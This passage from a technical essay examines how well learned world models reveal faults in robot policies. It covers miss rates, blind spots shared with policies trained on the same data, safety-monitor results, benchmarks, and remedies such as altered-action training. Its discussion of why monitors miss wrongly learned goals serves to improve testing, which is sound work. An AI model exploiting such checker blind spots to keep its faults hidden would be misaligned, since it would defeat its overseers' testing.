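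By the same formula, running the weaker checker twice would leave 0.13 faults, fewer than in any row of the table, if each run has a fresh 30% chance of missing any given fault. But the 0.3 could also mean that the checker always misses the same 30% of faults, in which case a second run finds nothing new and 0.42 remain. Pairing the weaker checker with the same-data world model leaves 0.30 in both cases, as long as the two miss faults independently of each other.

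The result also depends heavily on the hidden faults being common. If the policy had each of them with probability 0.05, like the other faults, the covariance would be zero. The same-data world model would then leave 0.135 faults and the weaker checker 0.15, so the world model would be slightly better despite its blind spot.

Counting faults treats them all as equally serious. Littlewood and colleagues therefore give a second version of the model, which replaces pᵢ with the chance that fault i is present and causes a failure on a random input. The sum is then the failure rate after the check. Suppose that each of the eight ordinary faults, when present, causes failure on one input in ten, and each hidden fault on one in 1,000. The same-data world model leaves more faults than the weaker checker, but the failure rate after its check would be lower, at about 0.5% compared with 1.2%. This version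 suits faults that all do similar damage. For a wrongly learned goal that rarely shows but does great harm when it does, a tester would also have to weight each failure by the harm it causes.

### Why the miss rate changes when the policy does

Developers can't measure a checker's miss rate once and reuse it for every new version of the policy, because the rate is an average weighted by the policy's mix of faults. If further training removed all eight ordinary faults from the policy in the example, the same-data world model's average miss rate would rise from 71% to 95%, even though the world model hadn't changed.

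In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) observed this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate safety monitor braked when it detected an imminent collision. The monitor used conventional code and a laser sensor that the driving network did not have. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, with and without the monitor.

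In the lightest traffic, the version from the second stage crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the final version 0.29 times. But the monitor prevented 76% of the earlier version's crashes and only 57% of the final version's. With the monitor on, the earlier version crashed 0.120 times per kilometre and the final version 0.125 times, so the final version was slightly less safe even though it drove better on its own. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the final version crashed 26% less often than the earlier one when neither had the monitor, and 18% more often when both did.

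Multiplying the final version's crash rate by the monitor's old miss rate predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over four levels of traffic. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low. All versions of this car drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can happen, making no claim about how common it is. The result is still a useful warning because the monitor and the network shared neither sensors nor a method. A separate checker can become less effective just because training removes the mistakes it is good at catching.

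### What to believe when a search finds nothing

The expected number of faults left helps a tester choose a check in advance. Once a search has come back empty, the tester needs the probability that a particular fault is present anyway. If the check never reports a fault that isn't there, Bayes' rule gives

P(fault present | nothing found) = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

One hidden fault in the example has a probability of p = 0.5 before any search. If the same-data world model finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49. If the weaker checker with other data finds nothing, it falls to 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. An empty search multiplies the odds of a fault by m, so it would take 24 empty searches with an m of 0.95 to match one with an m of 0.3, even if each search were independent.

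If the two hidden faults arise independently, the policy starts with a 25% chance of having neither. A search that finds nothing raises this chance to 26% if it uses the same-data world model and to 59% if it uses the weaker checker. The expected number of faults, out of all ten, falls from 1.4 to 1.02 with the world model and to 0.59 with the weaker checker. These figures are higher than the 0.99 and 0.42 in the table because the table also averages over searches that find faults, which the developers then fix.

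False alarms weaken the evidence further. If the check reports a fault in a sound policy with probability f, an empty search multiplies the odds of a fault by m/(1 − f). When m is 0.95 and f is 0.05, this ratio is 1, so the search provides no evidence about whether the policy has a fault.

The tester will usually be unsure of m too. Suppose 0.95 and 0.3 seem equally likely. For one empty search, the tester can use their average, 0.625, and the probability of the fault falls from 0.5 to 0.38. For two empty searches, the correct figure is the average of the squares, 0.50, not the square of the average, 0.39. The probability of the fault is therefore 0.33 instead of 0.28. The difference between 0.50 and 0.39 is Eckhardt and Lee's variance again, which here comes from the tester's uncertainty about the checker.

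### The numbers nobody has yet

For a real policy and world model, almost every input to this calculation is a guess, including the list of faults. The sum over that list is likely to be too low, because it leaves out the pm of any fault the tester didn't think of.

Estimating p for a given fault means training the policy many times and counting how often the fault appears. Littlewood and colleagues considered the equivalent measurement impractical for ordinary software because it would take many separately written programs. Repeated training is easier with small networks, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed by training more than 1,000 agents, but a large robot policy is too expensive to retrain that often. Developers could try smaller versions of the policy, though nobody knows how well the results would apply to the full-size one.

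The measurements closest to m come from WorldFailBench, in which Zhang and colleagues compared seven world models with a conventional simulator. In a set of two-armed robot tasks, the world models misjudged how often policies made planning and execution errors by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. In pairs of similar scenes chosen because a policy's success rate differed sharply between them, the world models understated the difference in 95.2% of comparisons, which is the kind of optimism that would make m high.

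Neither figure can be converted into a miss probability. A world model can get the overall frequency of failures right while showing them in the wrong scenes. It can also greatly underestimate how often a policy fails in a scene and still show the failure in some rollouts. If a policy always fails in some scene and the world model shows failure in only 20% of rollouts, a tester who runs ten independent rollouts and investigates every failure has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. So m depends on the world model, the number of rollouts, and what the tester counts as a warning.

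There is also no measurement of whether two world models' misses are independent for each fault, which the calculations for combined checks assume.

Some decisions need only a rough value of m. In the worked example, the same-data world model leaves 0.04 ordinary faults plus a number of hidden faults equal to its m for hidden faults. The weaker checker leaves 0.42 faults in total, so the world model leaves fewer only if that m is below 0.38. A tester choosing between the two needs to know only whether m is above or below that threshold.

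## Testing the world model on policy failures that are already known

A tester can estimate a world model's miss probability by testing it on failures that the policy has already made in reality. If a robot drops a mug whenever the handle points away from it, an imagined rollout from the same starting scene should end with a dropped mug. If the mug reaches the shelf instead, the world model has missed a known fault. Four research groups published tests of roughly this kind in 2026. Some found that world models reproduce failures poorly, while others found close agreement with real robots.

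### The procedure

The tester first runs the policy in the real environment, or in a conventional simulator that serves as the reference, and records each failure with its starting images, the robot's state, the instruction and the version of the policy. A single failure may be bad luck, so each one needs repeating with fresh random seeds. Zhang and colleagues took this precaution in part of *WorldFailBench*. They looked for pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points over ten runs each. They then fixed the list of pairs, ran the policy ten more times in each scene, and used only the new results. Without the new runs, the differences between some pairs would have been exaggerated, and the world model would have been wrongly marked down for not reproducing them.

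Next, the policy acts inside the world model from the same starting scenes, and the tester counts how many failures recur. A failure should count as recurring only if the rollout shows the same mistake. If the robot originally dropped the mug, a rollout in which it never reaches the mug doesn't reproduce that failure. The rollout also needs enough time, or an unfinished success will look like a failure. Zhang and colleagues let rollouts run 1.2 times as long as the reference run. When they extended 3,500 failed rollouts to the simulator's maximum length, only 17 turned into successes.

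A known failure may not recur even when the policy is rerun in the real environment, so the count of failures the world model misses needs a baseline. Suppose a tester has 40 verified failures, and the policy repeats 36 of them when rerun in the real environment and 22 in the world model. The raw miss rate is 18/40, or 45%, but the real rerun also did not reproduce 4 of the failures. Relative to the baseline, the miss rate is 1 − 22/36, or 39%.

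The list should also include successes, because a world model that turned every rollout into a failure would reproduce all 40 failures and still be useless. In one simulated task, Zhang and colleagues found that three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18% to 36% of reference runs, but in at least 98% of runs in a world model called DreamDojo.

The sample size is the number of unrelated kinds of fault, so forty recordings of the same dropped mug count as one. If the world model reproduces all of ten unrelated kinds, its miss probability could still be as high as 0.26 (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). Seven kinds without a miss would be enough to bring that bound below the threshold of 0.38 from the earlier worked example.

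The known failures are only those that ordinary testing exposed, so they are not a fair sample, though that calculation treats them as one. A wrongly learned goal may show only in scenes that nobody has staged. A tester can partly correct for this by planting a fault, for example by training a policy on recordings with a known spurious correlation and then staging scenes where the correlation doesn't hold.

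### What WorldFailBench found

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. They tested five policies on 20 tasks, with 50 reference runs for each combination, and then ran the same policies inside seven world models from the same starting scenes. They also repeated the reference runs to measure how much results vary when nothing changes.

The benchmark has three tests. The failure-reason test compares how often each policy makes planning errors, such as going for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The failure-stage test compares where in the task the policy goes wrong, for example while grasping or placing. The failure-boundary test uses 60 pairs of similar scenes that differ in the position, orientation or size of one object, and checks whether the world model predicts the change in the policy's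 success rate.

| RoboTwin result | Best world model | Worst world model | Repeated reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.597 | −0.307 | 0.942 |
| Correlation of failure types | 0.402 | −0.102 | 0.814 |
| Correlation of failure stages | 0.095 | −0.123 | 0.903 |
| Average error in how often each failure type occurs | 15.9 points | 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
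| Correct direction of change when an object moves | 68.5% | 49.1% | 100% |
| Correct direction when an object turns | 59.0% | 25.6% | 95% |
| Correct direction when an object changes size | 75.8% | 28.8% | 100% |

The correlations are computed across the five policies within each task and then averaged over tasks. Random variation can't explain the low figures, because the repeated reference runs agree closely on every measure.

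DW05, the world model with the best success-rate correlation, scored only 0.052 on failure stages. Its correlation for planning errors, the type closest to a wrongly learned goal, was 0.456. In a task of arranging blocks by size, a policy called FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In rollouts from DreamDojo, another world model, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on those rollouts would have tried to improve placing instead of grasping.

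In the clearest boundary example, a policy called LingBot-VLA-v2 had to adjust a bottle. In the reference simulator, the policy always succeeded when the bottle was turned to −60° and never when it was turned to −80°. Four world models predicted that success would rise from −60° to −80°, and one predicted no change. A2World and GE-Sim correctly predicted a fall, but of 20 percentage points instead of 100.

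The 95.2% figure given earlier for understated changes is 400 out of 420 predictions, from seven world models on 60 pairs each. The predictions are not independent, because all seven models were tested on the same pairs. The failures were highly repeatable. Two batches of reference runs gave changes that differed by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points on average, even though one different result in ten shifts a success rate by 10 points. The world models' average errors were between 46 and 72 points, so they were missing failures that occur almost every time, which should be the easiest to reproduce.

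A world model can understate the effect of a change without being optimistic. If it ignores the change, it may predict success in both scenes, which would hide a fault, or failure in both, which would raise a false alarm. On LIBERO, a set of simulated single-arm tasks, one policy's success at putting a book in a desk organiser fell from 100% to 70% when the book was turned by another 10°. Three world models predicted 0% at both angles.

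Zhang and colleagues also tested six of the world models against a real G1 humanoid robot sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. The average error in how often each failure type occurred was smaller, at 9 to 24 percentage points. They did not repeat the real runs, so it is unclear how much of that error is ordinary variation between runs.

### Why a good average can hide a fault

A world model's success rate for a policy mixes two kinds of error. Let s be the policy's real success rate, u the share of its real failures that the world model shows as successes, and v the share of its real successes that the world model shows as failures. The predicted success rate is then

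ŝ = s(1 − v) + (1 − s)u = u + (1 − u − v)s.

If u and v are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, ŝ increases linearly with s, so the correlation between predicted and real success rates is exactly 1, however large u is. For example, if u is 0.4 and v is 0, the world model shows 40% of failures as successes but still ranks the policies correctly. Policies that really succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time appear to succeed 52%, 70% and 88% of the time.

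Matching the success rate itself is a stricter test, but errors can still cancel. When a policy succeeds half the time, the predicted rate is correct whenever u equals v, even if both are 0.4. Matching the success rates of several policies is better evidence if those rates are very different. If u and v are the same for every policy, all the predictions can be correct only if u and v are both zero.

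Even then, u is an average over all of a policy's failures, and common ones dominate it. A world model could reproduce every dropped cup and still miss the one scene in a hundred where the robot reaches for the wrong object. Its predicted success rate would be off by only one percentage point.

### The favourable results

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the best agreement between predicted and real success rates, in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They tested six general-purpose robot policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots, using 90 matched sessions for each. Their world model, HF-WM, generated a video of each session, and GPT-5 judged whether the task had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.41 percentage points.

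The small average difference is more informative than the correlation. If the six policies' real success rates were well spread and the world model's error rates were similar for all of them, the world model could not have turned many failures into successes. But 2.41 points is only about two sessions in 90, so a fault that appeared in two of a policy's sessions could be missing from every rollout without making that policy's difference unusually large.

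The set-up was also easier than the one in *WorldFailBench*. HF-WM received the first image and the actions recorded in the real session, so the policy never reacted to a generated image. If the real gripper had closed beside a cup, the recorded actions already contained the mistake, and HF-WM only had to show its consequences. When a policy acts inside a world model, the generated images must also lead it to make the same mistake. Replaying recorded actions also can't find new failures, because it needs a real run.

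Replaying the actions of a failed run in the world model is still a useful first step for a tester with known failures. If the replay ends in success, the world model has mispredicted the consequences of those actions. If the replay also ends in failure, but the policy succeeds when it acts inside the world model, the generated images have probably changed the policy's behaviour.

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran policies inside the world model and compared predicted and real success rates on four tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes, and on the steps within each task. GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates than three entries from a public competition, two of which tended to overestimate success. The paper's headline improvement of 14.9% is over a general video model, on the average of six measures of the generated videos, such as image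 quality and how closely the robot arm follows the reference path. It doesn't show that the world model reproduces 14.9% more failures.

Ma and colleagues also show why video quality can be a bad substitute for counting failures. People scored the competition's rollouts from 0 to 3, giving 2 or 3 when the outcome matched reality and 0 or 1 when it did not. Entries with steadier backgrounds tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45), partly because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background. A vision-language model trained to imitate the human scores matched them exactly for 87.8% of videos and came within one point for 99.2%. A score that is off by one point can still be wrong about the outcome, because a 1 means the outcome did not match reality and a 2 means it did.

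These results can all be true because the studies measured different things. Tu and colleagues pooled each policy's sessions across tasks and replayed recorded actions. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, let them react to generated images, and examined particular failures. The world models were also trained differently. Zhang and colleagues adapted theirs to each set of tasks using expert demonstrations, whereas HF-WM was given extra training on deliberately altered actions and GigaWorld-1 learned from recordings that included failed runs. Training on altered actions or failed runs may reduce optimism, but no study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

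### Optimism is not the same as a shared blind spot

*MiraBench* measures a world model's optimism without using a policy. It takes action sequences that succeed and alters them so that they should fail, while keeping the starting scene the same. The six kinds of alteration are too little grip force, early release, slipping while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist and overshooting the target. Optimism is the share of these altered rollouts that the world model shows as successes, and failure preservation is the remaining share.

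The 12 world model configurations preserved between 12.8% and 87.2% of the known policy failures. The six that took numerical robot commands all preserved less than 50%. The smaller version of DreamDojo fell from 48.7% to 23.1% after further training on mostly successful recordings of a humanoid robot, while its completion rate for normal tasks rose from 14% to 92%. All the published scores fit a test set of 39 or 40 cases, so this model probably went from preserving 19 failures to preserving 9.

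The scores are hard to explain by optimism alone. The larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of normal tasks before this further training, yet it preserved only 12.8% of failures. Taken literally, it showed success far more often when the actions should have failed than when they should have worked. But the two scores come from different evaluators. The failure test also compares each altered rollout with the unaltered one, so it may partly be counting rollouts in which the altered actions made no difference.

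An optimistic world model misses failures whichever policy makes them. Failures are correlated when the world model is especially likely to miss the faults that this particular policy has. In the earlier notation, a world model that shows success in every rollout misses every failure, but its misses are not correlated with the policy's faults, because P(M | F) = P(M) = 1. A world model with a shared blind spot might show dropped cups accurately and still predict a reward when the CoinRun character runs past the coin to the wall.

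This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Recordings of failed grasps could make a world model less optimistic about grasping, but they would not teach a CoinRun world model that a bare wall gives no reward. Replacing a world model's training data with another set of successful demonstrations might remove the blind spot it shares with the policy but leave it too optimistic.

None of the four studies varied whether the policy and the world model shared training data, so none can separate the two explanations.

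| Study | Role of the policy | World model's training data | Shared with the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Acts inside the world model | Separate pretraining, then the same expert demonstrations for all the world models | Overlap not stated, though the policies also learned from demonstrations on the same simulators |
| Tu and colleagues | Supplies recorded actions | General pretraining, then about 45,000 robot and 83,000 human recordings | Not stated |
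| Ma and colleagues | Acts inside the world model | More than 12,000 hours of video, including successes and failures of GigaBrain policies | The world model learned from recordings of the same family of policies; overlap in demonstrations not stated |
| *MiraBench* | None | Different for each world model | Does not apply |

The DreamDojo comparison in *MiraBench* comes closest, because it tests the same world model before and after a change in its training data. It suggests that training on mostly successful recordings can make a world model more optimistic. But the comparison doesn't include a policy, so it can't show whether a world model is worse at revealing the faults of a policy trained on the same recordings. The low scores in *WorldFailBench* could result from a shared blind spot, general optimism or pessimism, or scenes that are hard to simulate.

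### A matched-and-crossed experiment

The missing comparison needs two datasets, A and B, with a policy and a world model trained on each. What follows is a proposal, as no published study seems to have done this. The experimenter collects verified failures of both policies and replays each failure in both world models. Let m_AB be the miss rate for failures of policy A in world model B, and likewise for the other three pairs. The effect of sharing data is

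S = ½[(m_AA − m_AB) + (m_BB − m_BA)].

Each bracket compares a matched pair with a crossed pair on the same failures. If world model B is uniformly better than world model A, one bracket rises and the other falls by the same amount, so S doesn't change. If policy A's failures are harder to reproduce, both terms in the first bracket rise equally and their difference stays the same. Optimism that affects all four pairs equally also cancels out. The table illustrates this with invented miss rates.

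| What is going on | m_AA | m_AB | m_BA | m_BB | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both world models are equally optimistic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| World model B is better | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Shared data causes blind spots | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Optimism and shared blind spots | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The datasets must contain different spurious correlations. If the experimenter split one set of CoinRun recordings at random, the coin would be beside the wall in both halves. All four miss rates could then be high and S would be close to zero, even if the correlation in the recordings had caused every miss.

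In CoinRun, dataset A could always put the coin beside the end wall and scatter purple crates elsewhere. Dataset B could put the coin anywhere in the level, but always on a purple crate. Each dataset would then separate the coin from the feature that the other pairs it with, provided that A includes runs in which the character touches a crate without a coin and B includes runs in which it reaches the end wall without finding a coin there. The datasets should otherwise match in size, graphics, difficulty and proportion of successful runs. Training the policies by offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored trajectories instead of new play, would give each policy exactly the same data as its matched world model.

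The experimenter would first have to confirm that the policies had learned the wrong goals. Policy A should run past coins to the wall, and policy B should head for crates with no coin on them. The test levels would separate the coin, the crates and the wall, and repeated runs in the real game would provide the baseline. The experimenter would need to count ordinary failures, such as falling into a hazard, separately. If the objection to shared data is right, S should be large for the wrong-goal failures and close to zero for the ordinary ones.

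The test requires several copies of each policy and world model, trained with different random seeds, because the seed can change which substitute goal a network learns. A thousand rollouts from a single pair would measure that pair precisely but provide little evidence about the effect of sharing data. The world models should also be trained from scratch. If both started from the same pretrained video model, blind spots from pretraining could raise all four miss rates, and S would measure only the effect of the later data.

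Training many copies of a large robot policy would be expensive. Two groups that use the same type of robot could run a cheaper version of this test by exchanging world models and verified failures. This would show whether each group's world model was worse at revealing the failures of its own policy. However, their datasets would probably differ in many ways at once, so a positive S would not identify the correlation responsible.

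## Using different data for the world model

If a world model misses a policy's faults because both learned from the same recordings, the world model can be trained on different ones. This helps only if features that always occurred together in the old recordings sometimes occur separately in the new ones. A tester can therefore compare datasets by counting, for each pair of features on the list, the trajectories that contain one feature without the other.

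### What each source of data can separate

The table applies this test to four possible data sources for a CoinRun world model. It also covers a second pair, an action and its usual outcome, because recordings of a skilled policy rarely show an action going wrong.

| Source of data | Separates the coin from the end wall? | Separates an action from its usual outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same policy in new levels from the same generator | No | Hardly |
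| Random play in the same levels | No | Yes |
| Levels with moved coins | Yes | Yes, if some runs miss the coin |
| General video, such as recordings of other games | Perhaps | Seldom, because most video comes without recorded actions |

However many levels a developer adds from the original generator, none will separate the coin from the wall. The extra levels would make the world model better at drawing hazards and predicting jumps, so its rollouts would look more convincing, but it would still miss this fault.

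Training on levels where the coin has been moved solves the problem directly, but only if someone thinks to move the coin. Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty because so many features never vary in training. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic on data from a user who usually met friends in restaurants. In that data, booking a restaurant and booking what the user prefers were nearly always the same action, so more diaries from the same years would hardly have helped to distinguish the two goals.

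General video shows coins in many places, so training on it might teach a world model to keep a misplaced coin in its predicted frames. But only the CoinRun recordings show where the game's 10-point reward arrives, so the training data for a reward head would be as ambiguous as before.

Pretraining the world model on general video makes it different from the policy only if the policy didn't start from the same video model. Cosmos Policy, a robot system that Xu and colleagues tested, is a fine-tuned video model that predicts actions, future observations and the value of an action (roughly, how promising it is) in a single network. Its policy and world model therefore share their pretraining, robot data and weights.

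### How much separating data a policy needs

The standard measurements for CoinRun date from 2022 and concern policies. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the policy much better at pursuing it, and that larger shares helped more. Their main experiment used 100,000 training levels, and 2% of a set that size is 2,000 levels. They counted runs in which the character died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end without the coin, so they could tell whether a policy had learned a better goal or had only become better at playing.

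Shah and colleagues varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be, instead of how often it was moved. A policy trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere, even where it had never seen one. The training coins were 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, so the coin was away from the end in about two-thirds of the levels. That is far more than 2%, but the coin's positions covered a much narrower range.

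Neither result gives a general threshold. In Langosco's maze, moving the cheese within a small region near the corner was not enough. A developer has to measure the threshold for each pair of features, and nobody seems to have measured it for a world model in CoinRun.

A policy can also fail to learn from separating data in its training set. In a small grid game that Shah and colleagues built, a character earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it while it has no shield. They trained one policy on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields, so it collected fewer apples. It did this even though training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields. Policies trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this fault.

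A reward head trained on the 25-step recordings would have to predict zero reward for picking up a shield, or its training loss would be high. A world model could therefore expose this fault even if it learned from exactly the same data as the policy. Shah and colleagues didn't train a world model, so this is an inference, but it suggests that shared data is less worrying when it contains a few separating trajectories than when it contains none.

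### Altering actions and recording what happens

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu et al., October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what data a world model needs. The evidence concerns actions and outcomes, not objects and their positions. The paper's method, CureWM, starts with a recorded success, such as a robot arm picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere. Xu and colleagues then change the actions from some point onwards, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the cup early. They make several versions of each change, from mild to severe.

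The altered actions then run in a simulator or on the real robot, and the actual outcome becomes the label. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned released world models on the original data and the resulting successes and failures, without changing the architecture or the training objective.

The main test used Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Goal, one of the four groups of simulated tasks in LIBERO. A value above 0.5 counted as a prediction of success. Before the repair, the model predicted success for 79% of 484 action sequences that had failed when executed. It gave those failures an average value of 0.601 and the matching successes 0.603. It barely distinguished them despite having general video pretraining and official training data in which 300 of the 2,000 recordings were failed runs.

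CureWM added 822 recordings of altered actions, 242 of them failures. As a baseline, Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model for the same number of steps on the official data alone. Each cell in the table gives the baseline result, then the CureWM result. Discrimination is the probability that the model gives a random success a higher value than a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. False alarms are successes that the model scored as failures.

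| LIBERO tasks | Failures scored as successes | Discrimination | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (source of the altered actions) | 79.5% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

The 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs. The worst scored 43.0% and the average was 37.9%. Most of the demonstrations behind the test failures also appeared in the official training data, although their altered versions did not.

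A predicted success should multiply the odds of failure by m/(1 − f), the multiplier introduced earlier, where m is the share of failures scored as successes and f is the false-alarm rate. On LIBERO-Goal, the multiplier was 0.795/0.690, or 1.15, before the repair, so a predicted success was very slight evidence that the action would fail. After the repair, it was 0.302/0.620, or 0.49, so a predicted success roughly halved the odds of failure. This is a real improvement, but a single prediction is still weak evidence.

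A low miss rate means little by itself. On LIBERO-10, the repaired model gave almost everything a low value, so it scored only 9 of 359 failures as successes, but also only 2 of 331 actual successes.

The repair also transferred to some kinds of failure better than others. Xu and colleagues left one kind of alteration out of training at a time and tested the model on it. On one set of failures, when loose grips were left out, the share of loose-grip failures scored as successes fell from 81% to 45% in one run and 19% in another. On a second set, when tilted wrists were left out, the share of tilted-wrist failures scored as successes rose from 58% to 70% in both runs. A tester can't assume that a model trained to recognise dropped objects will recognise other mistakes.

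### Why the choice of failures matters

Many developers already have recordings of their policy failing and may wonder whether altered actions are worth the trouble. Xu and colleagues ran their policy for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 new failures. They compared 140 of these with 140 failures from altered actions, keeping the number per task, the successful recordings and the training time the same. They measured the value gap, the average value of the successes minus that of the failures.

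The gap was 0.124 after training on altered actions and 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. Training on the policy's failures did reduce the share of failures scored as successes, from 79.3% for the baseline to 66.9%, but mainly by lowering all the values. The model did not become much better at distinguishing failures from successes.

Xu and colleagues designed the altered actions to show different outcomes from the same starting point, which may be why these actions worked better. When the robot does the same thing up to the grasp and then loosens its grip, the recording isolates the effect of the grip. None of the policy's own failures began with exactly the same action as a recorded success from the same starting state.

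But the comparison favours altered actions, because the 484 test failures came from the same kinds of alteration. A test on a policy's own failures would be more relevant for checking that policy, and might narrow or reverse the difference. A separate experiment in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, is closer to such a test. There, the score for telling successful drawer and door runs from failed ones rose from 0.634 to 0.839 after training on altered actions that included drawers and doors, but only to 0.674 when the training covered grasping alone.

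The method requires running the altered actions. Of the 822 altered recordings, 580 turned out to be successes. When Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 as failures, the value gap on the main test was 0.103 instead of 0.282.

The predicted values also improved more than the predicted videos. On 231 of the test failures, the share with success-like values fell from 72.7% to 28.1%, while the share with success-like final images fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%. So the repair would help someone reading the values more than someone watching the rollouts.

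The videos improved more on a real robot arm. Xu and colleagues used Ctrl-World, which generates video, and compared its predictions with images of a recorded success and a recorded failure. After fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone, the predictions looked more like the success than the failure in 27 of 30 failed attempts to move a cup. With CureWM, this fell to 10 of 30. In a second task, the arm had to pick up a red cube but sometimes grasped a different object instead, which is the closest the study comes to testing a wrong goal. Training on altered actions also helped on this task, but training on the cup task gave little benefit for the cube task.

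Altering the character's actions in CoinRun doesn't move the coin, but the same method could work for altering the scene. A developer could take a successful run, move the coin, replay the actions in the real game and record where the reward arrives.

### Play, simulated failures and pretraining

Robots can also produce varied outcomes by themselves. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model suggest instructions, such as pushing or stacking the objects in front of a robot arm, and deliberately vary the wording. A general-purpose robot policy tried to follow these instructions. The varied wording made the policy behave less predictably and led to slips, collisions and missed grasps. The system could run unsupervised for up to eight hours.

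Yin and colleagues used the resulting world model to predict the success rates of 18 policies, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.877 with the real rates. They also trained world models on recordings of people operating the robot. In some recordings people carried out set tasks, and in others they played freely with the objects. Training on free play gave the worst policy evaluations of all, even though free play is more varied.

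When Yin and colleagues replayed recorded actions, the model trained on human play predicted missed grasps and collisions more accurately than the model trained on human demonstrations. But when policies acted inside the play-trained model, its images often became blurry. Yin and colleagues suggest that the extra variety in the play data didn't help here because people at play move the robot in ways that policies don't.

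A world model needs recordings that differ from the policy's in the listed features, but it also has to be accurate in the situations the policy gets into. Recordings from another robot policy may be a reasonable compromise. Play data still can't break correlations that the robot's actions don't affect.

Examples of failure can also come from a conventional simulator. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed successful simulated grasps with the gripper slightly out of position and kept the runs in which it failed to lift the object. These failures made up 10% of the data for the final fine-tuning. They then compared predicted and real success rates for three policies on four tasks.

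The line that best fitted the predictions was 18.4 + 0.76s without the failure data and 10.5 + 0.82s with it, where s is the real success rate in per cent. For a policy with a real success rate of 10%, the predicted rate fell from 26% to about 19%. The formula ŝ = u + (1 − u − v)s from the previous section gives a rough interpretation. If the error rates were the same for every policy and task, the share of failures shown as successes (u) fell from 18% to 11%, while the share of successes shown as failures (v) rose from about 6% to 7%. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so most of the benefit would not have been visible from the correlation alone.

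Prophet, the world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, could generate realistic failures after fine-tuning only on successes, most likely because of its pretraining. The developers made Prophet by training a general video model, Cosmos-Predict2, on more than 31 million trajectories sampled from several robot datasets. They then fine-tuned both Prophet and the original Cosmos-Predict2 on 150 recordings of a robot moving objects other than carrots, and tested how well each predicted what would happen when the robot moved a carrot. On a scale where 1 means that everything moves in the right direction, Prophet scored 0.13 and Cosmos-Predict2 scored 0.05. Prophet also had a memory of earlier frames, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

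The evidence for Prophet's failures consists of example rollouts, without a miss rate, and *PlayWorld* reports a contrary result. The models that Yin and colleagues trained on human recordings were also pretrained on general video and a large robot dataset, but their most common error was still to show success where the real robot had failed. Broad pretraining can evidently help, but a tester should measure its effect on known failures before relying on it.

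Prophet also learned a correlation that would be harmful in a checker. While recording demonstrations of a robot pulling tissues from a box, people sometimes adjusted an object's position partway through, and Prophet sometimes generated similar adjustments in its rollouts. Its developers present this as a sign of fidelity, but a generated adjustment could make a policy appear to succeed when it would fail without someone there to help.

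### Why not give the data to the policy?

If testers with separating data already know about the pair, and the policy can learn from the data, they should usually train the policy on it and remove the fault. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin in a small share of levels helps more than building an elaborate detector for policies that ignore coins.

A world model can learn from data that would be useless or harmful to the policy. For example, it can learn what dropping a cup looks like from a recording that would teach a policy that imitates it to drop cups. General video often has no recorded actions for a policy to imitate, and simulated failures may come from a different robot.

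Cosmos Policy shows the conflict because one network serves as both policy and world model. In RoboCasa, Xu and colleagues trained it for 5,000 steps on a mixture that included failed grasps. Its value gap rose from 0.017 to 0.067, but it opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. When they stopped training it to predict the actions in failed recordings, it succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts, with a value gap of only 0.031. Longer training restored most of the lost skill but halved the gap. On LIBERO, the repair barely affected the policy, which succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, compared with 96.8% for the baseline.

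The objection also assumes that someone has identified the fault. A broad dataset may separate features that nobody thought to list, so a world model trained on it could reveal a fault no one was looking for. If the policy can learn from the same dataset, developers should consider training the policy on it too, but they will still want to know whether the training worked.

### Sharing one dataset or making two

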